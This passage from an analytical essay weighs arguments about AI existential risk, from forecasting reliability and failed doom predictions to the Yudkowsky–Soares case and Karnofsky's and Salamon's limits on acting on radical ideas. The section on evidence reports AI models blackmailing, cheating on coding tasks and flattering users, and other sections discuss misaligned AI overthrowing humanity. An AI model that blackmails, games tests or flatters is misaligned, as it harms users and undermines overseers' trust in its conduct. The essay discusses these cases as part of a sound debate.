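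Carlsmith knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it by making each figure conditional on the earlier ones. He also redid the calculation with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. That agreement is weak support, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, for example if somebody released a dangerous system by accident or built one out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

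People with much higher estimates think the other routes deserve a far higher probability than that. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each would give a total chance of about 40%. But a motivated pessimist can raise the total by adding routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower it by adding stages, so arithmetic can't settle whether catastrophe requires one particular sequence of events or would result from many different ones. Carlsmith himself felt that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

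### Numbers without a basis

Multiplying probabilities is pointless if they are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic.

A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to point to similar cases, as an insurer does when it sets a driver's premium from the accidents of comparable drivers, but there are no earlier superintelligences to compare with. The second is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a civilisation-ending asteroid arrives, although nobody has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and the extrapolation involves only physics. No such theory covers technological progress and the behaviour of governments.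 The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement, and forecasters normally earn that trust by having been right about other things.

A good forecasting record would not help much here, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Because they differ only on rare events, their scores are nearly the same. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's formula gives a much smaller number when the minimum is higher, but even a minimum of 10% would require something like ten thousand forecasts.

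The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a proven record put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most such figures are too high because the field attracts believers and rewards conviction, much as Cegłowski described.

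Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a similar fondness for numbers. Many authors calculated probabilities or thresholds, which the reviewers think makes speculation seem objective. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. The review offers readers an "AI X-risk heuristic", a checklist of questions about whether the author treats catastrophe as a calculable event, equates machines with people, or stands to gain from the alarm.

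The checklist is better at catching weak papers than at measuring the risk. For instance, Bareis and colleagues complain that a considerable share of the papers tie loss of control to machine consciousness or sentience, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on either. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that these futures are too speculative for policymakers to prioritize. That goes further than their evidence, because an author who omits the supply of chips may still be right about the danger.

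The usual reply to this line of objection is that ignorance is not reassuring. In 2023 Cowen argued that every particular outcome of so large a change is remote, including catastrophe, so the possibility of catastrophe shouldn't impress anyone and people should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with rationalists, answered him there in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. A hiker who can't identify a mushroom has no basis for an exact probability that it is poisonous, but he would be foolish to treat that as a reason to eat it. Alexander put the existential risk from AI at 33%, so he expected things to turn out well, but he said he would still consider the argument a bad one if they did.

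This is a good answer to Cowen, but it doesn't support Alexander's own 33%. It also only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't infer that AI is safe. They accept that one can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object when companies or other private decision makers use such forecasts. But they argue that governments in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Because they hold that whoever wants the restriction has to prove the case for it, they examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and set aside why they might understate it.

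That is a principle about coercion, and a reader can accept it and still think the danger is just as great. It does not help someone decide what research to fund, since refusing to fund it is also a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

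### The record of failed apocalypses

Some critics point to what became of earlier warnings rather than addressing the details of the argument. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 magazine history, recalls that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to end civilisation, but none has. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

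In Palladium's chronology, people did not fear that technology would destroy civilisation when the Industrial Revolution began. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public did not share their worry. Only after the First World War did large numbers of people come to believe that technology would destroy civilisation, because they expected each war to bring worse weapons. If people had a constant appetite for doom, they would have had similar fears in the 1770s. The fear came after machine guns had killed men by the hundred, so it was at least partly a response to evidence. It was also half right. In 1932 T. A. Rickard ended a history of mining with a warning that civilisation might be destroyed by forces it had created and could not control, and thirteen years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs.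 Palladium concedes that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the trend.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, draws a firmer conclusion. It argues that every past prediction that the world was about to end has been wrong, so anyone who makes a new one must show why it is different. Climate scientists can do this. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all predicted warming and ten matched the observed rate. The student thinks AI researchers can't, because they have promised too much since the 1950s. Japan, for example, put $850 million into a celebrated "Fifth Generation" project that fizzled out in 1992. But the people who made these failed predictions were mostly enthusiasts who expected capable machines too soon. Their mistakes are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but are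 little evidence about whether people could control such a machine once they had it. AI systems have also come much closer since then to doing what researchers promised.

How much the record of failed predictions counts against the AI prediction depends on which predictions are included. A rule from the mathematician Laplace says that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1/(n + 2). This gives the AI prediction a 1 in 6 chance of coming true if we count Palladium's four earlier apocalypses, and 1 in 1,002 if we count a thousand religious prophecies. Neither figure should be taken seriously. The thousand prophets mostly relied on scripture, so their failures are a poor guide to a claim about engineering, and two of Palladium's four dangers, nuclear war and warming, are still dangers today.

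Believers like to compare people's position relative to superintelligence with chimpanzees' position relative to people. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape many aspects of the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out.

A better class would contain earlier warnings about AI itself. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten sketched the argument: safety researchers feared models trained with 10²³ operations, which turned out to be safe, and then feared models trained with ten times as many, which did too. This does count against the people who gave the warnings. It counts for less against the next warning, in the way that a bridge which has carried ten cars has not yet shown that it can carry a lorry. (How specific forecasts have scored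 is a separate subject.)

The student also noticed a stranger defect in the record, which is that nobody can look back on the extinction of humanity. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each pass through some danger. If it kills half of them, the 500 survivors will see only false alarms in their past, just as they would if the danger had been harmless.

The point is valid, but defenders can overuse it. Suppose someone who lived before the danger thought it equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If he is still alive afterwards, then by the ordinary rules of probability he should think it twice as likely that the danger was harmless, because he was certain to survive a harmless one and had only a 50% chance of surviving otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how such reasoning works when the observer could not have existed to see the alternative. The point also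 applies only to extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so a world that had often come close to extinction should have some near misses in its history.

Some fears have also ended because people investigated them. *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (Schliesser, 2026) describes how, after Newton, educated people worried that the solar system was unstable and that planets might collide. Work on the question advanced mathematics and astronomy, and the answer was more comforting than people had reason to expect. Schliesser doubts that investigation will end fears about AI in the same way. He thinks it very likely that AI systems will soon build their successors, too fast and too opaquely for people to notice a threat in time, and that no facts anyone is likely to discover could remove the dread. If so, the believers' confidence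 is also hard to test.

### Near-certainty and the demand for evidence

The complaint about testing is most damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its conclusion without saying "probably". Yudkowsky gave a reporter his estimate of 99.5% when they first met, according to the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Soares's own figure is above 95%. In RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), he called it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

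A review in Lawfare found the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If the thesis requires a favorable answer to all three, 95% confidence in it requires about 98% confidence in each answer. Carlsmith gave 40% to each of the closest equivalents of the first two, though he was writing about a wider class of systems.

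Yudkowsky and Soares would say that survival is the outcome that depends on a chain of successes. In their view, an AI's goals develop in training rather than by design, and very few of the goals that could emerge would leave room for people. Soares says in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that AI is "grown not crafted". Engineers can only test systems too weak to defeat humanity, and once a system is strong enough, a mistake is final. Every developer who gets that far also has to succeed. If there are five and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the end would come, but a beginner can predict that he will lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves.

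Barnett and colleagues reply that this is a theory illustrated with stories. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why training goes wrong contains a dialogue between two aliens and several scenes at an invented company, but almost no experiments. The three critics expect a theory about training to predict something about existing models, though they don't demand that it be tested on a superintelligence.

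Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced creatures who love ice cream. They say training will likewise produce goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. They say training is more like education because it adjusts every connection in the network directly. A child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, for example, will very likely grow up to think so too.

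Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in the book's online supplement. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT starting to flatter users after an update. They say such behavior is expected if training gives a model alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human vices. The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after their essay, is consistent with both theories, since people also break rules to do well in a test.

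Models have behaved well in millions of conversations, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers trained the models "over and over and over" until they said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues find this absurd. They argue that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument here. Nobody rewarded the colleague thousands of times for bringing cookies, and friendliness that was trained into a system reveals less about its motives than friendliness that appears unprompted. For the same reason, a model's misbehavior is more informative when it happens despite training. But this shows only that people can't yet tell what a model wants, not that its successors will want something lethal. If present models reveal little about a superintelligence's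 motives, they can't justify 99% confidence, and nearly all the support for that figure has to come from theory.

The remaining dispute is about whether there will be only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are too strong to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. Developers could find and correct faults during that time, as they have with each generation of chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI systems to dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they say, the adults will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". One reader defended the underlying idea by saying that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until a system is very capable. That is possible, and if it is true, the decisive test comes too late to be useful. A claim that can't be tested in advance may still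 be correct, but it is much harder to be nearly certain of it.

Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, advises anyone who estimates a risk to include the chance that the estimate is mistaken. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone if Yudkowsky's argument is sound, and has a 20% chance of doing so if the argument is flawed. Someone who is 90% sure of the argument should put the overall risk at 92%. To reach 99.5%, they would have to be more than 99% sure of it. Few philosophical arguments about an unprecedented event, even good ones, deserve that much confidence. The same correction applies to people who put the risk near zero, and it barely changes more moderate estimates.

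### Karnofsky's objections of 2012

Holden Karnofsky raised several of these doubts in May 2012, long before the language models arrived. He was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend donating to it. He found the institute's scenario far more specific than it first appeared, because it depended on many separate claims all being true. Pinker makes the same complaint, but Karnofsky gave more of the reasoning behind it. He also thought that even an AI that met the institute's own definition of friendly would be extremely dangerous, because a small error in a theory that nobody could test might be fatal. And he rejected the argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of helping justified a donation.

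Karnofsky's most original objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. He suggested that advanced AI might likewise remain a tool that gives answers and leaves the action to people. Carlsmith allows for this possibility in his second premise, which he gave a 20% chance of being false, mostly because systems that plan and understand power might turn out not to be very useful. Companies have since worked hard to build AI agents that act for their users, so the hope that AI will remain a tool looks weaker than it did in 2012.

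Karnofsky addressed the institute's claims at their strongest and included a section on how he might change his views. The people he was criticising voted it one of the most popular posts on their site.

He did change them. In 2016 he wrote that he had originally assumed AI experts had good reasons for not being worried and weren't bothering to explain them. After getting to know the field better, he decided that no discipline had real expertise on the question, so he gave the experts' silence little weight. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, made AI risk a priority and gave money to MIRI, the institute he had once advised donors to avoid. From 2021 he explained the danger to general readers in a series of essays, and *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* lists him as one of the writers who explicitly rank misaligned AI among the most important existential risks. Astral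 Codex Ten (2023) collected estimates from people worried about AI. Karnofsky's was 50%, on a somewhat related question, and the others ranged from 2% to Yudkowsky's, which was above 90%.

His change of mind carries some weight because he had already published his objections. But he mainly retracted an inference from the experts' silence, which removed a reason for doubt without proving that the fear was justified. In the same 2016 post, he said that he had come to think more highly of the effective altruists, many of whom already shared the fear, so they may have influenced him. Carlsmith worries about a similar influence on himself. The people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues "heavily selected for being concerned", and he expects that to distort his thinking in ways he can't fully correct.

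## The case for taking ideas seriously, and its limits

Someone who knows that his friends or a clever argument can mislead him still has to decide what to do about a conclusion he can't refute. Most people don't act on it, but the rationalists came to see acting on it as a virtue. Much of what their critics call fanaticism begins with that practice.

### Beliefs that connect

In *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Newsome (2010) pictured a person's beliefs as a web. To take an idea seriously is to change one belief and then revise every other belief it affects. His best example was losing a religion, because a person who stops believing in God has to revise many other beliefs. Newsome wanted people to reason about why an idea might be wrong as well as right, rather than believe whatever they hear. He also wanted them to work out what would follow in each case, and to notice when the truth of the idea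 would greatly change what they ought to do.

The opposite habit is compartmentalization, which means keeping beliefs from affecting one another. Newsome's examples include statisticians who play the lottery, and an AI researcher who is sure that no God protects the universe but never infers that a powerful machine could be dangerous. He held up Yudkowsky as a model because, after reading that machines might one day surpass human intelligence, Yudkowsky decided that the idea had to affect everything else he believed. Most people would have thought it a neat idea and gone back to their work.

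Newsome listed ideas that he thought deserved more attention: existential risks, the arrival of superhuman AI, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), cryonics and world economic collapse. Sixteen years later, governments argue about AI, but nobody has built the nanotechnology or revived a frozen person, and the world economy has not collapsed. These aren't failed predictions, because Newsome was listing things to investigate. But the list does show that being willing to follow ideas doesn't help much in choosing which ones to follow.

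Newsome himself warned that some ideas damage people's mental health and that it can be rational to stay ignorant of them. He later added a notice to the post saying he no longer endorsed it, and in 2012 he published a list called "Posts I repent of", which a reader points to for his reasons. The phrase remained in use after he withdrew his support. LessWrong's *Taking Ideas Seriously*, a short definition for users of the site, says the practice lets people act on a new idea sooner but leaves them vulnerable to "convincing-but-wrong arguments".

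Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, attributed some of the compartments to accident in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010). A mind can't recheck every belief whenever it learns something, so a person who knows that there are no ghosts may still be frightened in a haunted house. Other compartments persist because they feel good. People enjoy concluding that their friends' politics are correct, or that the best way to help the world is to stay in their present job, and they avoid thinking about an unpaid bill because it hurts. Another of her examples is the pleasant thought that one's latest theory is important enough to build a career on, which can tempt AI safety researchers as much as anyone else.

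### The argument in its favour

Put as premises, the case for the disposition is:

1. Most people hold beliefs whose consequences they ignore.
2. Ignoring the consequences protects people from bad ideas and from good ones alike.
3. When a warning is true and almost nobody acts on it, the few who do act can achieve far more than they would in a crowded cause.
4. So people who can tell true warnings from false ones should work out what follows from their beliefs and act on it.

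*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Goetz, 2009) argues against the conclusion but provides some of the best evidence for the first two premises. It describes how the writer A. J. Jacobs spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible, which meant wearing tassels and refusing fruit from any tree less than five years old. Many Americans call the Bible God's word, but Jacobs found that hardly any of them were troubled by not doing these things. Goetz also points out that Americans long professed that all people are equal without freeing their slaves or letting women vote. The gap between belief and action did no harm in the case of the fruit trees, but it allowed the great evil of slavery to continue among people whose professed belief in equality should have led them to end it.

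The third premise is about leverage. Suppose that a precaution would save 1,000 lives and that any one of ten officials could order it. The tenth official adds almost nothing if the other nine are ready to act, but all 1,000 lives depend on him if none of them will.

Rationalists often cite the coronavirus pandemic as such a case. In late February 2020, when most Americans were carrying on as usual, Jacob Falkovich urged LessWrong readers to prepare in a post called "Seeing the Smoke". The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. 75% of the people who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Falkovich's warning was right, although people naturally remember the warnings that came true. Following it also risked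 much less than leaving a career for a catastrophe that never comes, because people could eat the extra rice and beans they had bought even if there was no pandemic.

AI is the larger and more disputed example. One of Goetz's readers said that people love films about small groups who save the world, and say that every life matters equally, but that they thought the founders of the Singularity Institute were weird for acting on both ideas. Another reader replied that nobody minds people trying to save the world, and that the institute seemed weird because its method sounded like science fiction. The second reader is probably right about the public's reaction. But if the danger were new, we would expect the method to seem odd, so its oddness is weak evidence that the institute was wrong. If the danger is real, the few people who worked on it in the 2000s had enormous leverage, which would have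 magnified their mistakes as well as their successes.

Yudkowsky has attacked two common reasons for not accepting strange conclusions. The first is what he named the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds absurd. In 2007 he argued that it is a poor guide to the future, since much of modern life would have sounded absurd to people a century or two earlier. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he argued against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that a person who disagrees with the experts should assume he is mistaken, because cranks feel just as sure of themselves.

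Yudkowsky answers by asking whether the experts have much to gain from being right. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economists he had read who thought the bank was creating too little money, partly because its officials would not personally profit from a better policy. The bank changed course in 2013, and he counted the improvement in Japan's economy as confirmation. This is a single case, and he chose it. He was also picking a side among economists, which is easier than outthinking all of them. Still, an attentive amateur can sometimes make that choice well, and modest epistemology would rule it out.

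Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposes a simpler test in *Crazy New Ideas* (2021). He accepts that most implausible ideas are bad, but he would not dismiss one that came from a reasonable expert in the field. Such a person knows how the idea sounds and proposes it anyway, so he may know something that his listeners don't. Graham's rule gives people good reason to listen to Hinton today, but it would have given them none to listen to the self-taught Yudkowsky in 2005. If the danger is real, anyone following the rule would have learned of it years late.

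### Why a good argument may deserve no weight

The fourth premise is limited to people who can tell true warnings from false ones, and the strongest objection is that most people can't.

Goetz compares ideas to infections. Communities that have lived with a religion for centuries learn which parts of it to ignore, but new converts have no such immunity. He remembers missionaries' stories of converts who refused to be taught by women, as scripture seemed to require, or who expected God to cure their diseases because they had prayed. Reasoning can also destroy the immunity, because it exposes the blind spots that kept a dangerous belief harmless but doesn't always expose the danger in the belief. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a LessWrong post from 2017, puts the problem in logical terms. Someone who already believes P and learns that P implies Q now has to believe Q, even if P was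 a bad idea that he had never acted on.

The converts are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader of Goetz's post noted that people choose to convert, so converts are likely to have been zealous already. Also, if P implies Q and Q is plainly false, the right response is to give up P rather than accept Q. Goetz suggests something close to this when he advises people to listen to their feelings and to suspect their reasoning if its conclusion repels them.

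His test is more useful for conclusions about what to do than for conclusions about what will happen. Revulsion at the conclusion "I ought to kill this man" is a good reason to look for a mistake, since moral feelings are part of the evidence about what people ought to do. But revulsion at the conclusion "this disease will kill millions" is no evidence about the disease. Similarly, a person's horror at human extinction is no evidence about whether AI will cause it, but if he believes it will and plans a murder as a result, his horror at the murder should stop him.

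A commenter on Newsome's post, rwallace, defended keeping beliefs in separate compartments, as warships have compartments so that one hole doesn't sink the ship. He argued that everyone holds at least one bad idea, and that it does little damage if it stays where it is. He gave the example of a biochemist who wrote a carefully researched book against evolution that, according to rwallace, a layman could refute in five minutes. He thought the man's faith in God had led him to the error, and that he would have avoided it by keeping his faith away from his work. The bad idea rwallace most wanted to contain was the Singularity. Someone replied that a ship with compartments is still a poor ship if holes are common and nobody mends them because each floods only one room.

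Scott Alexander gives this position its fullest defence, although he is worried about AI himself. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose skilfully argued revision of ancient history was mostly false. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five theories exclude one another, at least four are false, so an argument that feels like proof in that field is right at most one time in five.

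Alexander concluded that in ancient history he should ignore arguments and believe the professors. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness and thinks it is correct reasoning. If a listener finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, he learns nothing from being convinced and should keep his earlier opinion. Alexander still trusts his own judgement on most subjects. But he thinks that for "99% of people, 99% of the time", taking ideas seriously is a mistake, or at least the last skill they should learn. People who can't out-argue a swindler or a demagogue protect themselves by refusing to be talked into anything weird.

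He is also glad that some people never learn to be helpless. They are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but they are also the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone takes for granted is wrong. So his argument is about who should follow strange ideas, and he leaves open whether any particular idea is true.

### What one more argument should do

Suppose that 1 in 50 of the persuasive arguments for some radical act is sound, and that Tom can't tell which. If he hears another, it has a 2% chance of being sound. If he had no other reason for the act, he should be 98% sure that he still has none, however convinced he feels.

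He shouldn't simply add such arguments up. If they were independent, 35 of them would make it slightly more likely than not that at least one was sound, because

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

But anyone who looks for 35 arguments can find them for almost anything, and arguments for the same radical act tend to share premises and come from the same few people.

Tom would do better to test the argument. Suppose he shows it to a specialist who approves 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones. Of 1,000 persuasive arguments, 20 are sound, and she approves 18 of those along with 98 of the 980 unsound ones. An argument she approves therefore has an 18 in 116 chance of being sound, or about 16%. If a second, equally accurate and independent specialist also approves it, the chance rises to about 62%. Someone who has spent years in a field may do such tests in his head, so he can reasonably act on an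 argument that a newcomer should ignore.

It is hard to know how often persuasive arguments turn out to be right, but people can get some idea by checking the ones that persuaded them. In *“Other people are wrong” vs “I am right”*, a LessWrong user lists ideas that once had the "ring of truth" and separates those that survived from those the user has since abandoned. The user admits to having been overconfident about the details even of the ideas that survived. The two sides of the debate over AI catastrophe disagree partly about how often such arguments are right. Specialists have checked the arguments for catastrophe and reached opposite conclusions. They also learned much of what they know from one another, so their approvals are far from independent.

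Even at 2%, an argument may deserve an evening's reading, which costs little. Acting on it is another matter. If a mistake would do one unit of harm, success has to do 49 units of good before the gamble breaks even (0.02 × 49 = 0.98 × 1). This is a demanding standard for most acts, but someone who says that the act will save a billion lives can meet it at once. Tom's doubt about his own judgement gives him no protection from an argument with large enough stakes. (How to treat tiny probabilities in general is a question for decision theory.)

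### Limiting what a single argument can do

Karnofsky described a way to get that protection in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, makes his best guess at every step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. He then gives more weight to the conclusions that would hold up better if he learned more.

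Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker multiplies the space charity's chance of success by the value of all the lives that space could hold. To be cautious, he then cuts this estimate by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate. He cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, which it could easily be if it counted enough future people.

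The cluster thinker instead limits how much any one calculation can count. He might give one point to the speculative estimate and two each to the quality of the organization, the opinion of experts and the record of similar charities. Vaccines then win by six points to one. If somebody discovers that space could hold a thousand times more people, the score doesn't change. Karnofsky says that an uncertain argument that a cause is 100,000 times better should count no more than one that it is ten times better. To persuade him, someone would have to make the argument less uncertain, because he doesn't accept an argument just because he can't find a flaw in it. He also wants stronger support for strange conclusions.

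He defends the ceiling by pointing out that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one dominate. If the output of one component of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would suspect a coding error. Long chains of reasoning are also fragile, because forgetting one condition that has a one-in-100,000 chance of holding ruins the answer.

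The ceiling does serious harm when the large number is right. Karnofsky accepts that, under his method, better management at one charity can count for as much as a goal 200 billion times more important at another. If the second charity's goal really is that important, choosing the better-run charity could be the worst mistake a donor ever makes. Cluster thinking is also hard to explain, and hard to argue with because a cluster thinker can accept every step of an argument and still decline to act on it. Karnofsky also concedes that people who rely on it often have sensible views on subjects they know little about, but improve less with study than sequence thinkers do. He suspects that the world has too little sequence thinking, and recommends using it to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

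His own history suggests that a strange cause can win support despite such a ceiling. Two years after he described it, he made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. If the early warnings were right, his caution from 2012 onward had delayed that support by several years.

### Rules against one's own cleverness

A cluster thinker can still talk himself into something terrible if enough perspectives seem to favour it. For firmer protection, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, proposes rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. For example, a person should never murder an innocent who has helped him, because he is far more likely to be mistaken than to have found a case where the murder is justified.

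He gives two reasons for such rules. The first is that people are poor judges of their own motives. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a companion post, he suggests that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to be corrupted by it. So if someone concludes that he should rob a bank for the greater good, his conclusion is better evidence that he is corrupt than that the robbery is a good idea. The second reason is that some acts, such as deceiving oneself, may seem to work for years and then go disastrously wrong in a way nobody had considered.

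Yudkowsky argues that even a careful person can't solve this problem by including these dangers in his calculation and robbing the bank if the benefits still outweigh the harms, because he would be relying on the same judgment that is in doubt. He compares the rule to a safeguard for an unfinished AI, which would shut down without reconsidering if it ever decided that it should deceive its programmers. A person likewise has to adopt the rule in advance, because he is least able to judge whether he knows better than his ethics when he is tempted.

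These rules matter most to people who expect a catastrophe, because almost any crime seems minor compared with extinction. Yudkowsky says that people urged him to lie about superintelligence to win supporters, and he thought they had no idea of the risks. The same rules would also stop someone who had concluded that he should attack a laboratory.

Yudkowsky himself gives an example in which following the rule could have done harm. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others set out to sink a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme. The watchman found them aboard, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, but decided that it might endanger the mission and just shook his hand. The sinking killed eighteen people. The watchman was the sort of person the rule protects, an innocent who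 had helped, but Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn Haukelid. He also thinks that Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway. So even his best example of a justified exception may have been a mistake, though Haukelid could not have known it. Yudkowsky does not call the rules absolute, so they allow for real exceptions, but people may also wrongly believe that they have found one.

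An injunction also covers only the acts it names. Someone who keeps every rule against lying, theft and violence can still give away his savings, leave his family for the cause or work until he collapses.

### Keeping hold of ordinary judgement

Salamon's advice addresses this quieter kind of damage. In a comment on her 2010 post, she wrote that someone who believes in hell but seldom thinks about it behaves fairly normally, while someone who works out the expected consequences might let fear of hell rule every action. She thought the harm came from letting a new claim overwrite what a person already knows, and she recommended keeping both.

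Suppose a programmer becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she follows Salamon's advice, she won't conclude that sleep, friends and savings are pointless, since she had good reasons to value them and most of those reasons still hold. She keeps in mind the evidence that doesn't fit, instead of rounding everything off to "we are doomed". If sensible colleagues who know the same facts aren't alarmed, she looks for an explanation. Before taking a drastic step, she asks what most people would do in her place, or what she would have done before she changed her mind, and does that if it looks like the better bet. One reader of Salamon's post had done something similar after losing faith in God, keeping the old ethics until there were good reasons to change particular parts. This limited the damage during the nihilistic period that followed.

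In 2010 Salamon thought that most LessWrong readers could avoid the dangers if they were careful. By 2020 she was writing about disorientation as a problem in its own right, describing how accepting an idea as large as the danger from AI can disable the everyday judgement people use to decide what is worth doing, much as happened to those who agonised over a cup of cocoa.

Her approach is the gentlest of these limits and the vaguest. Two people could follow it and reach opposite decisions about whether to leave their jobs, because it doesn't specify how much an old intuition should count against a new argument. It is also slow, which is a problem if the danger is close. And asking what most people would do brings back the difficulty shown by the smoke experiment, since most people were doing nothing in late February 2020.

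## Whether a motive counts against a belief

A programmer who follows Salamon's advice looks for an explanation when sensible colleagues aren't alarmed about AI, and she will soon find one. They own shares in AI companies, and people don't like to think about dying. Her colleagues can explain her fear just as easily, because she wants her life to matter and most of her friends are worried too. Both explanations may be true, but neither addresses whether AI is dangerous.

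In 1941 C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian essayist, coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he became so silly. The name comes from an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that he only says so because he is a man, and Ezekiel realises that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis accepted that people believe things because they want to, but he thought a critic had to show that a belief was false before explaining why anyone held it. If a man has done his accounts and thinks he is rich, for example, someone has to check his arithmetic to find out whether he is deceiving himself, because studying his character won't reveal it.

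The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the cause of a belief as if it were a flaw in the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this explanation is right, anyone who wants to reject what Marx wrote has to find something wrong with his reasons.

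The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan comes close to the fallacy in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk. He calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that is "mainly there because of science fiction", and he considers it about as likely as an alien landing. He may well be right that most people got the idea from science fiction. But people who aren't afraid of AI have seen the same films, so the films can't explain why only some viewers are worried. Novelists also sometimes imagine real dangers early, as H. G. Wells did when he put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914.

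### When the cause of a belief matters

Kahane doesn't think that causes are always beside the point. If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Most distorting influences are less random than a coin. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief came about in such a way:

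1. Something explains why a person believes a claim.
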